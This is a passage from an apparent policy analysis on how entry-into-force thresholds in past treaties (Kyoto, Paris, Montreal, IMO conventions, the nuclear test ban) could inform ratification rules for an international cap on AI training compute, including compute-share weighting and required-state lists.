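| States staying out | Share held by the rest | Margin above 55% | States that could then block alone |
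|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.0 points | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, Germany |

Japan and Germany ratified in mid-2002, which left Russia as the only state that could still block the protocol. A blocking share gives the most leverage to a state that does not much mind whether the treaty takes effect. The fifteen members of the European Union (EU) at the time had about 24 per cent between them and could have blocked the protocol more easily than Russia, but they wanted it to succeed.

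The formula also gave no weight to some large emitters. China's ratification in August 2002 added nothing to the total, because the share condition covered only industrialised states. Ukraine was in that group, but its ratification in April 2004 did not count either, because the table covered only the 34 states that had reported their emissions by the day of adoption, and Ukraine had not.

### What Russia obtained

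Russia had little to lose by ratifying. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and after the collapse of the Soviet economy its emissions in 1999 were 38 per cent below that, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. It could also sell its unused allowances to other countries. But the United States' withdrawal, which gave Russia its veto, also made the protocol less valuable to Russia, because there would be less demand for allowances and probably a lower price. At a summit in September 2002, the prime minister promised ratification in the very near future, while a deputy economics minister said that Russia had no economic interest in the protocol.

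Russia sought its reward for ratifying Kyoto in its negotiations to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). To join, it needed to agree terms with the EU, which regarded Russia's low domestic gas prices as a subsidy. In January 2004 the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen told a German parliamentary committee that Russia seemed to want a political package, in which it would ratify Kyoto in return for easier terms of entry.

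That April the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, called the protocol a "big, valuable card" for Russia. It suggested a compromise in which Russia would raise domestic gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five or six years, to between 2.5 and 3 times their starting level. India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* reported that the deal the EU and Russia reached in May required Russia only to double them by 2010.

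On 21 May 2004 President Putin said that EU concessions in the WTO talks would "inevitably have an impact on our positive attitude to the Kyoto process". The lower house of parliament approved ratification in October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house by 139 to 1, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

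Putin's own words are strong evidence that Russia linked Kyoto to its deal with the EU, but weaker evidence of how much the EU conceded for Kyoto. The EU also had commercial reasons to settle with Russia, and the terms of the deal do not show which concessions it would have made anyway.

Russia's hesitation accounts for about twenty-three months of the nearly seven years between the Kyoto Protocol's opening for signature in March 1998 and its entry into force. The protocol's detailed rules were unfinished until the Marrakesh Accords of November 2001, which led to ratification, according to a United Nations legal note. Most industrialised parties ratified in 2002. Based on the shares in the table, even a prompt Russian ratification would not have brought the total to 55 per cent until Poland deposited its instrument on 13 December 2002.

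### Paris and the joint deposit

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, kept Kyoto's two thresholds of 55 but counted the emissions of all parties. Under Article 21, it would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Counting all parties made the largest shares smaller. The UNFCCC table for Article 21 gave China 20.09 per cent, the United States 17.89, the members of the EU 12.08 together and Russia 7.53. China and the United States together held 37.98 per cent, which was too little to block the agreement from entering into force.

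Without China and the United States, the other countries held 62.02 per cent of the emissions counted under the Paris Agreement, only 7.02 points more than it needed to enter into force. Russia's 7.53 per cent would therefore have given it a veto, as it had under the Kyoto Protocol. China and the United States removed that possibility by depositing their instruments together on 3 September 2016. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2016) counted 26 parties with 39.06 per cent of emissions after those deposits, of which the other 24 parties held only about 1 per cent.

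The joint deposit by the two largest emitters cut the share of the remaining states' combined emissions needed for entry into force from 89 per cent to 27 per cent. After it, no other single state could hold up the agreement.

The remaining ratifications of the Paris Agreement came quickly. Sixty parties had joined by 21 September, when the United Nations held a special event for deposits, so the agreement already had enough parties. It still needed a larger share of global emissions, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Paris climate agreement to take effect Nov 4* (2016) put at about 52 per cent on 4 October. Ten more countries, including Germany, France and Canada, then deposited their instruments, and by the next day Bioenergy International (2016) reported 74 parties and 58.82 per cent. Germany had the largest share of the ten, 2.56 per cent, and the others would have met the threshold without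 it, so none of them held the decisive position that Russia had held under the Kyoto Protocol. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

By ratifying the Paris Agreement, China and the United States made its threshold much easier to reach. Other governments did not necessarily ratify because those two had, since the United Nations was pressing every government to join in autumn 2016. Ratifying also demanded less of governments than it had under Kyoto, because each party to the Paris Agreement sets its own emissions target. How quickly the Paris Agreement took effect is therefore poor evidence of how quickly states would ratify a binding cap on AI training.

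### Montreal's undefined shares

To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Its text did not define "estimated global consumption" or list any country's share.

Enough states ratified the Montreal Protocol before its target date of 1 January 1989. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, however, the Secretary-General, as depositary, did not announce entry into force until information from the parties had confirmed that they accounted for the required two-thirds of global consumption of the controlled substances. The confirmation arrived in time, and the protocol took effect on the target date, about fifteen months after its adoption. If the total had been closer to two-thirds, the depositary might have had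 to decide a dispute between governments without agreed figures.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol required only twenty ratifications for its 1999 amendment, with no minimum share of consumption. The ozone hole had reached a record size, and they wanted to extend the controls to new substances quickly. A simple count was enough partly because the main consumers had already joined the treaty, which suggests that a treaty may need weighting most at its start.

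### Tonnage and the flags of ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, has often weighted ratifications by gross tonnage, a measure of ship size. Its 2004 Ballast Water Management Convention covers the water that ships carry for stability, which can spread invasive species between ports. The convention was to enter into force twelve months after ratification by thirty states with at least 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. A state could have blocked it alone only by holding more than 65 per cent, and none came close. The convention still took more than thirteen years to enter into force, in September 2017.

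Tonnage was a poor guide to which states mattered, because a ship counts towards the state whose flag it flies, and owners can register their ships under almost any flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run large registries for foreign owners, so ships owned by a company in Athens may count towards Liberia's share. Coastal states that suffer from invasive species may have few registered ships. The United States has a small registered fleet for a country with so many ports, and it regulates ballast water under its own law without having joined the ballast water convention. A treaty weighted by computing power would raise a similar question about whether a data centre counts towards the country where it is located or the country whose firm owns it.

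The Ballast Water Management Convention required ratifying states to hold 35 per cent of world merchant tonnage but set no reference year, so their combined share moved while states were ratifying. Suppose they have 345 million tons in a world fleet of 1,000 million, or 34.5 per cent. If their fleets grow by 5 million tons while the world fleet grows by 50 million, their share falls to 33.3 per cent although none of them has withdrawn. In late 2015 new ratifications brought the total so close to 35 per cent that the IMO had the tonnage figures checked and found it just short. Finland, which has a small fleet, took the total to 35.14 per cent in September 2016. By then 52 states had joined, far more than the thirty required.

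The Hong Kong convention of 2009, on the safe recycling of ships, tried to include the states that recycle ships as well as those that register them. To enter into force, it needed fifteen states with 40 per cent of world tonnage, and their combined maximum annual recycling volume over the previous ten years had to equal at least 3 per cent of their combined tonnage. The recycling condition kept large registries with little recycling capacity from bringing the convention into force on their own. It also made the threshold harder to reach, because each large registry that joined raised the recycling volume required. If states with 400 million tons had ratified, they would have needed 12 million tons of recycling a year, and another registry with 150 million tons would have raised that to 16.5 million.

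Liberia, which has a very large ship registry, and Bangladesh, which has many recycling yards, joined the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling on the same day in June 2023. The convention entered into force two years later, sixteen years after its adoption. These dates don't show how much of the delay was due to the tonnage-based ratification formula, because recycling yards also needed expensive improvements. The Ballast Water Management Convention is similarly hard to interpret, because shipowners objected to the cost of ballast equipment.

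Commodity agreements are further evidence that several share conditions are hard to meet together. The 2001 cocoa agreement could enter into force only once exporting countries with 80 per cent of exports and importing countries with 60 per cent of imports had joined, so either side could delay it. According to the United Nations handbook, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 never definitively entered into force, although such agreements often start provisionally.

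### Choosing the year, the table and the count

Fixing the reference year prevents the shifts in shares that complicated the ballast water count, but the shares go out of date. Russia's 17.4 per cent under Kyoto reflected its emissions before its economy collapsed. The Paris table used each state's latest report instead of a single year, so China's figure dated from 2005, India's from 2000 and the American one from 2013. The UNFCCC warned that the sum of these figures was not an accurate estimate of global emissions, but the total gave the depositary an agreed number to work with.

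The choice of data year can also decide who has a veto. If China's figure in the Paris table had been 60 per cent higher, to allow for growth since 2005, China and the United States would together have held about 44.6 per cent, less than half a point below the share needed to block entry into force. Negotiators will therefore argue about the year, and they should settle it before they adopt the text.

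The main evidence for publishing the shares in an annex comes from the Montreal Protocol, where the missing figures caused extra work but no delay. A published table also lets negotiators test the threshold against possible holdouts before they commit to it. By July 2003, states with 44.4 per cent of the industrialised world's emissions had ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Russia had not, so a threshold of 44 per cent would have let the protocol start without its consent. That would have removed Russia's bargaining power, but the protocol would have started with less than half of those emissions covered.

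Requiring a minimum number of parties as well as a minimum share prevents a few large states from bringing a treaty into force on their own. In the emissions table used for the Paris Agreement, China, the United States, Russia, India, Japan and Germany held 55.96 per cent, so a share condition alone would have let six states bring a global agreement into force. The minimum number of parties did not delay either climate treaty. Kyoto reached 55 parties in May 2002, two and a half years before it met its share condition, and Paris reached 55 parties about two weeks before it met its own. Neither case shows whether the extra parties made the treaty work better.

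## How could ratifications be weighted by computing power or by developers?

An AI treaty could borrow the Paris Agreement's entry-into-force formula and count computing power instead of emissions. Governments reported their emissions under common rules, but they do not report their AI computing power that way, so negotiators would have to choose what to count, find the figures and decide who confirms them. Each of these choices can determine whether a particular state is able to block the treaty by not ratifying it.

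### What to count

A treaty could credit a state with the AI chips on its territory, or with the chips its companies own anywhere in the world. It could also count training runs above a FLOP threshold, the AI chips a country's industry produces, or the large developers based there. If an American company trains its own models in its own data centre in Virginia, the United States gets the credit under almost every measure, but data centres abroad are harder to assign.

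One such case is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds it, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia, also American, supplies the chips.

| What the treaty counts | State credited with Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Installed chips by location | United Arab Emirates |
| Installed chips by the owner's home state | United Arab Emirates or United States, depending on which company holds title |
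| Training runs above a FLOP level | United States, if OpenAI trains models there |
| Chip output | United States by designer, Taiwan by factory |
| Developers above a size | United States |

The Abu Dhabi site is large enough to matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, ran 200,000 AI chips on about 300 megawatts. At that ratio, the site's one gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s. The site would therefore be worth about 4 per cent of that total, although its share will be smaller if the rest of the world builds quickly before it opens.

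Counting computing power by location suits a cap on training runs in each party's territory, because the host government can admit inspectors and cut off the electricity. But the host may have little interest in what the chips do. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reported a White House adviser's claim that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Those chips would add to Thailand's weight, although the company using them answered to the Chinese government.

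Counting compute by owner rather than by location increases the American share, because American cloud companies run data centres abroad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips and models, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total American share would be higher, because it would include other American owners. However, Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, which is reasonable for research but would not settle a dispute between governments.

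It can also be hard to tell which country an owner belongs to. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported 4.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A treaty could classify companies by their ultimate parent, as an American export rule of November 2026 does. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give companies with Chinese parents access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It treats data centres that do not answer questions about their customers as potential violators, but a treaty conference has no comparable power to make companies answer.

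Judging control by ownership or location can also give the wrong answer. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, and activity on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, the figures were one for companies and four for activity on its territory. They argue that neither connection by itself establishes government control.

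Weighting ratifications by chip output would give China very little weight. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Counting output by factory location would instead give most of the weight to Taiwan, which raises the separate question of whether chip-supply states should be required parties.

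### Shares by country

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States held about 75 per cent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and they believe, but cannot prove, that the distribution is broadly representative. The shares also changed quickly, with China's rising from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 40 per cent in 2022, then falling to 15 per cent in 2025.

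Newer figures from Epoch AI, based on tracking chips through customs records and production data, show that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts the American share of new supply at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

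A country's share also depends on the unit used. Banyan Hill gives China 18 per cent of the chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because Chinese chips are weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners, puts China at about 11 per cent measured by electrical power. For 2031, it assumes shares of 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the rest of the world, excluding the United States.

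| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Compute supplied since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Assumed compute in 2031 (Europe 2031) | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% |

These sources roughly agree, but this is limited confirmation because Epoch AI staff helped compile the Pilz dataset and the other figures rely on Epoch AI's data. The Chinese numbers are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, one based on chip supply and the other on the needs of Chinese models, but presents the estimate as accurate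 only to within an order of magnitude.

Smuggling alone can shift China's share of world computing power by several percentage points. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. The median implies a total of about 2 million, or 12 per cent of Stanford HAI's world figure. China's share would be about 9.5 per cent at the low end of the smuggling range and about 17 per cent at the high end. The evidence includes interviews, sale contracts and photographs from press investigations, and Epoch AI warns that some chips may be counted twice.

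Chinese companies also use chips outside China through remote access, so counting chips by user gives a different result from counting them by location. ChinaTalk's later article estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute abroad. If chips on Chinese territory are 10 per cent of the world total and four-fifths of what China uses, a count by user would give China 12.5 per cent.

### What a compute threshold would require

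With the shares from Pilz and colleagues, the United States can block any threshold above 25 per cent, while China can block only one above 85 per cent. A threshold of 60 per cent, close to the 55 per cent used for Kyoto and Paris, therefore can't be met without the United States but can be met without China. The United States could even meet it alone unless the treaty also set a minimum number of parties, so a training cap could take effect with the United States bound and China not.

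China's ratification is necessary only if the threshold exceeds 85 per cent. The United States and China can bring the treaty into force by themselves only if the threshold is no higher than 90 per cent, their combined share. A threshold in that range, such as 88 per cent, makes ratification by those two states both necessary and sufficient. Above 90 per cent, other states would also have to ratify, but none of them could block the treaty alone until the threshold exceeded 100 per cent minus the third-largest state's share.

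If China's share fell to 10 per cent and that of the other states rose to 15, the United States and the other states would together hold 90 per cent, so a threshold of 88 per cent would no longer require China. Raising the threshold to 91 would restore China's veto, but the United States and China would together hold only 85 per cent and could not start the treaty without other states that hold at least six points. No threshold could both require China and let the two countries start the treaty alone, because that is possible only while China holds more than all the remaining states combined.

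In the Pilz dataset, China's share exceeds the others' combined share by five points. In Epoch AI's figures since 2022, China has about 10 per cent and the others about 18. The 2031 assumptions also put China behind, with 15 per cent to the others' 16. Even in the Pilz dataset, the usable range of thresholds is fragile. If the count moved a site worth four points, such as Stargate UAE, from the United States to the Emirates, the range would shrink from 85–90 to 85–86 per cent.

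A voting-power index measures how often a state's ratification determines whether the threshold is met. The Banzhaf index is based on every possible group of ratifying states that meets the threshold. A state is decisive in a group if the group would miss the threshold without it, and its index is its share of all the decisive cases. As a simplification, the table treats the rest of the world as five states of equal size.

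| Shares: US / China / five others together | Threshold | Can it start without China? | Index: US / China / five others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 15 / 10 | 60% | Yes | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 75 / 15 / 10 | 80% | Yes, with three of the others | 51 / 17 / 32 |
| 75 / 15 / 10 | 88% | No | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| 75 / 10 / 15 | 88% | Yes, with all of the others | 44 / 42 / 14 |
| 72 / 10 / 18 | 88% | Yes, with all of the others | 35 / 32 / 32 |
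| 72 / 10 / 18 | 91% | No | 26 / 26 / 48 |

In the third row, 32 groups meet the threshold, and all of them include both the United States and China. Each of these two states is decisive in all 32 groups and the other states in none, so the index is split evenly between the two. If China's share drops to 10 per cent, 32 groups still meet the threshold, but one of them consists of the United States and all five smaller states. China is then decisive in 30 groups, the United States in 32 and each smaller state in two.

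China's index therefore falls only from 50 to 42, although it has lost its veto, because the treaty can start without China only if every other state joins. If the states other than the United States and China always ratified as a bloc, the index in the fourth row would be 50 for the United States, 50 for the bloc and zero for China. The index also treats all groups of states as equally likely to ratify, although in practice they are not. It is useful for finding accidental vetoes, but it cannot predict whether a state will use one.

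### Fixing and certifying the shares

Negotiators could write the shares into an annex when they adopt the text, or have the depositary use the latest figures as states ratify. Updated shares would be harder to manage for computing power than they were for ships, because they could change quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the computing power that exists a year after adoption would have been added during that year. Suppose that China held 10 per cent at adoption. Ignoring retired chips, its share a year later would be about 6.5 per cent if it received 5 per cent of the new supply, and about 17 per cent if it received 20 per cent.

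If shares were updated, one state could also alter another's weight. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports, from congressional disclosures, that the United States approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips have not necessarily been delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping those it was licensed to sell. But if each approved chip counted as one H100-equivalent, together they would amount to about 5 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total. With updated shares, Washington could therefore help create or remove a Chinese veto by granting or cancelling licences. Fixed shares would prevent this. They would go out of date, but that does little harm if negotiators have checked which states' ratifications the threshold requires on the day they adopt it.

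A fixed annex still needs numbers that governments accept, and states would have reasons to misreport them. A government that wanted a veto would overstate its computing power, and one that meant to keep a cluster outside the cap would understate it. Inspections would limit overstatement, because a state that declared a million chips might later have to show them. Understatement is the greater danger. A state that intends to ratify and cheat has little use for a veto, so the weighting would give it little reason to reveal a military cluster. China would also have to acknowledge its smuggled chips in order to count them.

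If one state declares a false figure, every other state's share changes too. If China declared a third of its 15 points, the declared total would fall to 90, and the American share would rise from 75 to 83 per cent. An independent estimate of world chip production would make a better denominator than the sum of national declarations, since Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of total compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. The gap between production and declared chips would then show roughly how many were missing. The threshold would have to allow for the missing chips, because if 15 per cent of the world's chips went undeclared, the ratifying states could never reach 88 per cent.

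Official trade figures do not remove the problem, because two governments can report different figures for the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling. A depositary with both sets of records would have to choose between them.

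The hardware reports in Miotti's draft treaty are meant to let others verify declared sites and detect secret ones. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, power consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. But the obligations in these drafts begin only when the treaty enters into force, so these methods could not certify the shares that decide whether it does, unless an interim body did the work beforehand. The more realistic precedent is the Paris table, whose total the UNFCCC declined to call an accurate estimate. The parties could adopt an annex of shares solely for entry into force and state that it has no bearing on later limits or inspections, though the annex would be partly a political document.

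### Conditions based on developers

A condition based on developers avoids some of these difficulties, because it depends on which states are home to the companies that train the largest models. Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's database of notable models show that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in it. The chip figures are much less clear, partly because cloud companies and other users hold many chips that no leading developer uses. Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers, although they may take a much larger share within a few years.

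Such a clause might read: "This Treaty shall enter into force on the ninetieth day after ratification by every State in which a developer had its principal seat on 1 January 2027 and had, by that date, trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP." It does not require an estimate of the world's total computing power, and one state's figure does not affect another's. Because the date is fixed, a state cannot gain a veto during ratification if one of its companies trains a model above the threshold.

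The FLOP threshold, however, determines which states are on the list. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, one of China's best-known models of 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 would have excluded it, and China would have been a required party only if another Chinese developer had exceeded that threshold. A much lower threshold would add states of little importance to the treaty. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models above 10^23 FLOP, which can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars to train.

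FLOP totals are also a poor guide to how close a developer is to the frontier. A study by the Institute for Progress in Washington, as reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, puts the American advantage in training compute at about sixteenfold but the Chinese lag in model quality at only about six and a half months. The study attributes much of this mismatch to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers also seldom publish their training compute, and Scher and colleagues say that confident estimates exist for only some models. A clause could use test scores instead of compute, but governments would have to agree on the tests.

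Assigning a developer to a state is difficult. Poleg's chart divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved, while Our World in Data assigns it to the country where the primary organisation is located. Both rules work for a chart, but in a treaty the first could require ratification by a state whose researchers contributed only a small part of the work, and the second would let a company move a veto by moving its headquarters. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a developer's home state may have to enforce the cap on computers in another state's territory.

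Companies cannot ratify an ordinary treaty between states, but the text can still refer to what they do. Under Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in whatever manner its text provides. The negotiators could require each ratifying government to certify that its large developers had signed binding undertakings under national law. This condition would show that domestic enforcement was ready before the cap began. But a single company could then delay the treaty by refusing to sign, unless its government could impose the undertaking by law. In that case, the treaty could instead require the government to pass that law before ratifying.

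Miotti's draft regulates companies only through governments. Each party accepts responsibility for regulating the developers under its jurisdiction, and must require anyone who develops a system between the draft's two thresholds to show that it follows the safeguards. Governments would also have to set up a channel for civilian developers to report dangerous AI work. Companies have a larger role in the International Labour Organization, where employers' and workers' delegates vote on conventions alongside governments, but only states ratify them. An AI conference could similarly let developers comment or vote on technical annexes without giving them a say over entry into force.

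### Would naming the states be simpler?

A clause that names the United States and China as required ratifiers needs no unit of computing power, annex of national shares or certifying body. Errors of several percentage points in estimates of China's share would not affect it, and neither would an export licence or a new data centre in Abu Dhabi. A threshold with fixed shares is in effect a list of required states, since any government could work out from the annex which states are indispensable. The formula adds only the risk that the figures make the wrong states indispensable.

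Using a formula to disguise a veto for two states may have some diplomatic value. Other governments may object to a text that grants the veto openly, whereas a formula lets every state's ratification count towards a common total. China might also prefer not to be singled out in a treaty that an American government had promoted. These are reasons to word the rule carefully, but they would not justify much extra uncertainty about who is bound.

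The treaty could describe the required states instead of naming them, for example as "the two States with the largest computing power in Annex A". This rule would still work if China's share fell to 10 per cent, provided that the table ranked states correctly. But at least one published ranking does not put China second. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, gave the United States 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia over 7 million. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which has a nearly identical American figure, used Epoch AI's dataset of clusters. The American total is more than twice Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world, so the ranking probably includes planned sites. A treaty that relied on this ranking would need the Emirates' ratification to enter into force, but not China's.

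The strongest objection to a list of names is that it cannot adapt. If a French or Emirati company trained a leading model while states were still ratifying, a treaty that named only the United States and China could enter into force without France or the United Arab Emirates. Adding a weighted condition to the names can help. The clause could require ratification by the United States, China and other states that together hold at least half of the remaining computing power in the annex. With Epoch AI's shares since 2022, that means 9 of the 18 points outside the two leading states. With the 2031 assumptions it means 8 of 16, and Europe, with 5, could not block the treaty alone. Because the clause names China, it would require China's ratification even if the annex got China's share badly wrong. A large error in the annex as a whole would change only how many of the smaller states had to join.

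## What happens if the United States or China does not ratify?

If a treaty names the United States and China as required parties, it cannot enter into force if either refuses to ratify, no matter how many other states do. The best-known example of such a clause is in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force because some of its forty-four required parties have not ratified it.

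### Why the test ban needs forty-four states

Governments negotiated the test ban from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. They all expected the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to join. India, Israel and Pakistan could also build nuclear weapons, and Britain, Russia and China in particular did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test.

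Naming the eight as nuclear-capable would have given India, Israel and Pakistan a status that other governments refused them, so the negotiators described the required states indirectly. Annex 2 lists the forty-four states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had power or research reactors, according to International Atomic Energy Agency tables. This description covered all eight, but it also required Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire to ratify because they had research reactors. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all forty-four have ratified.

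India had called for a test ban since the 1950s, but it opposed this one. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it objected that they could keep improving their weapons without explosions. The treaty also could not enter into force without India, which India saw as an attempt to force it to join. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign, and India then blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

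The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that inspectors might miss small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. These were objections to the ban itself, so a different entry-into-force rule would probably not have changed the result.

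Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides only a weak remedy for delay. If the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it can hold a conference on how to "accelerate the ratification process". They have done so about every two years since October 1999. The conferences decide by consensus and can urge the missing states to ratify, but they cannot waive the condition or remove a state from the list of those that must ratify. The first conference ended five days before the U.S. Senate rejected the treaty.

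Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Договор, не испытанный временем*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), reports that Moscow wanted the same status as the United States, whose government had announced during Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia could withdraw without giving the six months' notice and statement of reasons that the text requires of a party.

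Nine of the forty-four required ratifications are now missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications worldwide.

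### Did the list defeat the treaty?

The case against the test-ban treaty's list of required ratifiers is that it let a few states keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone. More than sixty states, including Britain, France and Russia, had ratified by the end of 2000, so a rule requiring any sixty ratifications would have brought the treaty into force by 2001. Those three powers would then have had a binding duty not to test, the parties could have demanded on-site inspections, and Russia could not have left without notice.

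The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It took effect about two months after they signed it, though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty was much easier to accept than a full ban because it let all three parties keep testing underground. A looser entry-into-force rule might also have put off some of the states that ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia in particular could have hesitated to bind itself while the United States and China stayed free to test.

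Others argue that the treaty has largely worked without entering into force. *Less testing was a choice* makes this case, and its author, Floyd, heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before it opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, adds that every signatory has complied. None has carried out a declared test since signing, and the treaty's monitoring network, which already operates, would probably have detected a test of any significant size.

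The treaty's contribution to this restraint is uncertain. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. After more than a thousand tests, American weapons designers had relatively little to learn from another, and they could use computer simulations instead. The treaty may have helped turn a convenient pause into a norm, and it gave China and France a reason to finish their last tests by 1996. But the norm has weakened. Kommersant reports that President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he meant to resume testing to match Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny the accusation.

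The conditions that helped the norm against nuclear testing survive are mostly absent from frontier AI. A state loses little by forgoing one more nuclear test, but it may lose a military and commercial lead by forgoing a larger training run. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from another continent, but no comparable network detects a training run in a data centre. A signed but unratified compute cap might slow some governments for a while, but the test ban gives little reason to expect the effect to last thirty years.

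### How the odds fall as required parties are added

If each of n required states independently has the same probability p of ratifying within, say, five years, the treaty enters into force within that time with probability pⁿ.

| Required parties | Each ratifies with 60% | Each ratifies with 80% | Each ratifies with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% | 86% |
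| 5 | 8% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |
| 44 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 10% |

If a treaty requires forty-four states to ratify and each is 95 per cent likely to do so, it has about a 10 per cent chance of entering into force. For an even chance, each state would have to be 98.4 per cent likely to ratify. If the treaty requires only two states, each 60 per cent likely to ratify, the chance is 36 per cent, so a treaty that depends on a few doubtful states can be more likely to enter into force than one that depends on many near-certain ones.

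The table assumes that every state on the list is equally likely to ratify. If one state is strongly opposed, this overstates the chance that all of them will ratify. For example, if forty-three states were certain to ratify and the last had a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all forty-four would ratify would be 5 per cent. Giving each state the average chance, about 98 per cent, would put it at 38 per cent. The test ban in 1996 was closer to this example, because the negotiators already knew that India would refuse.

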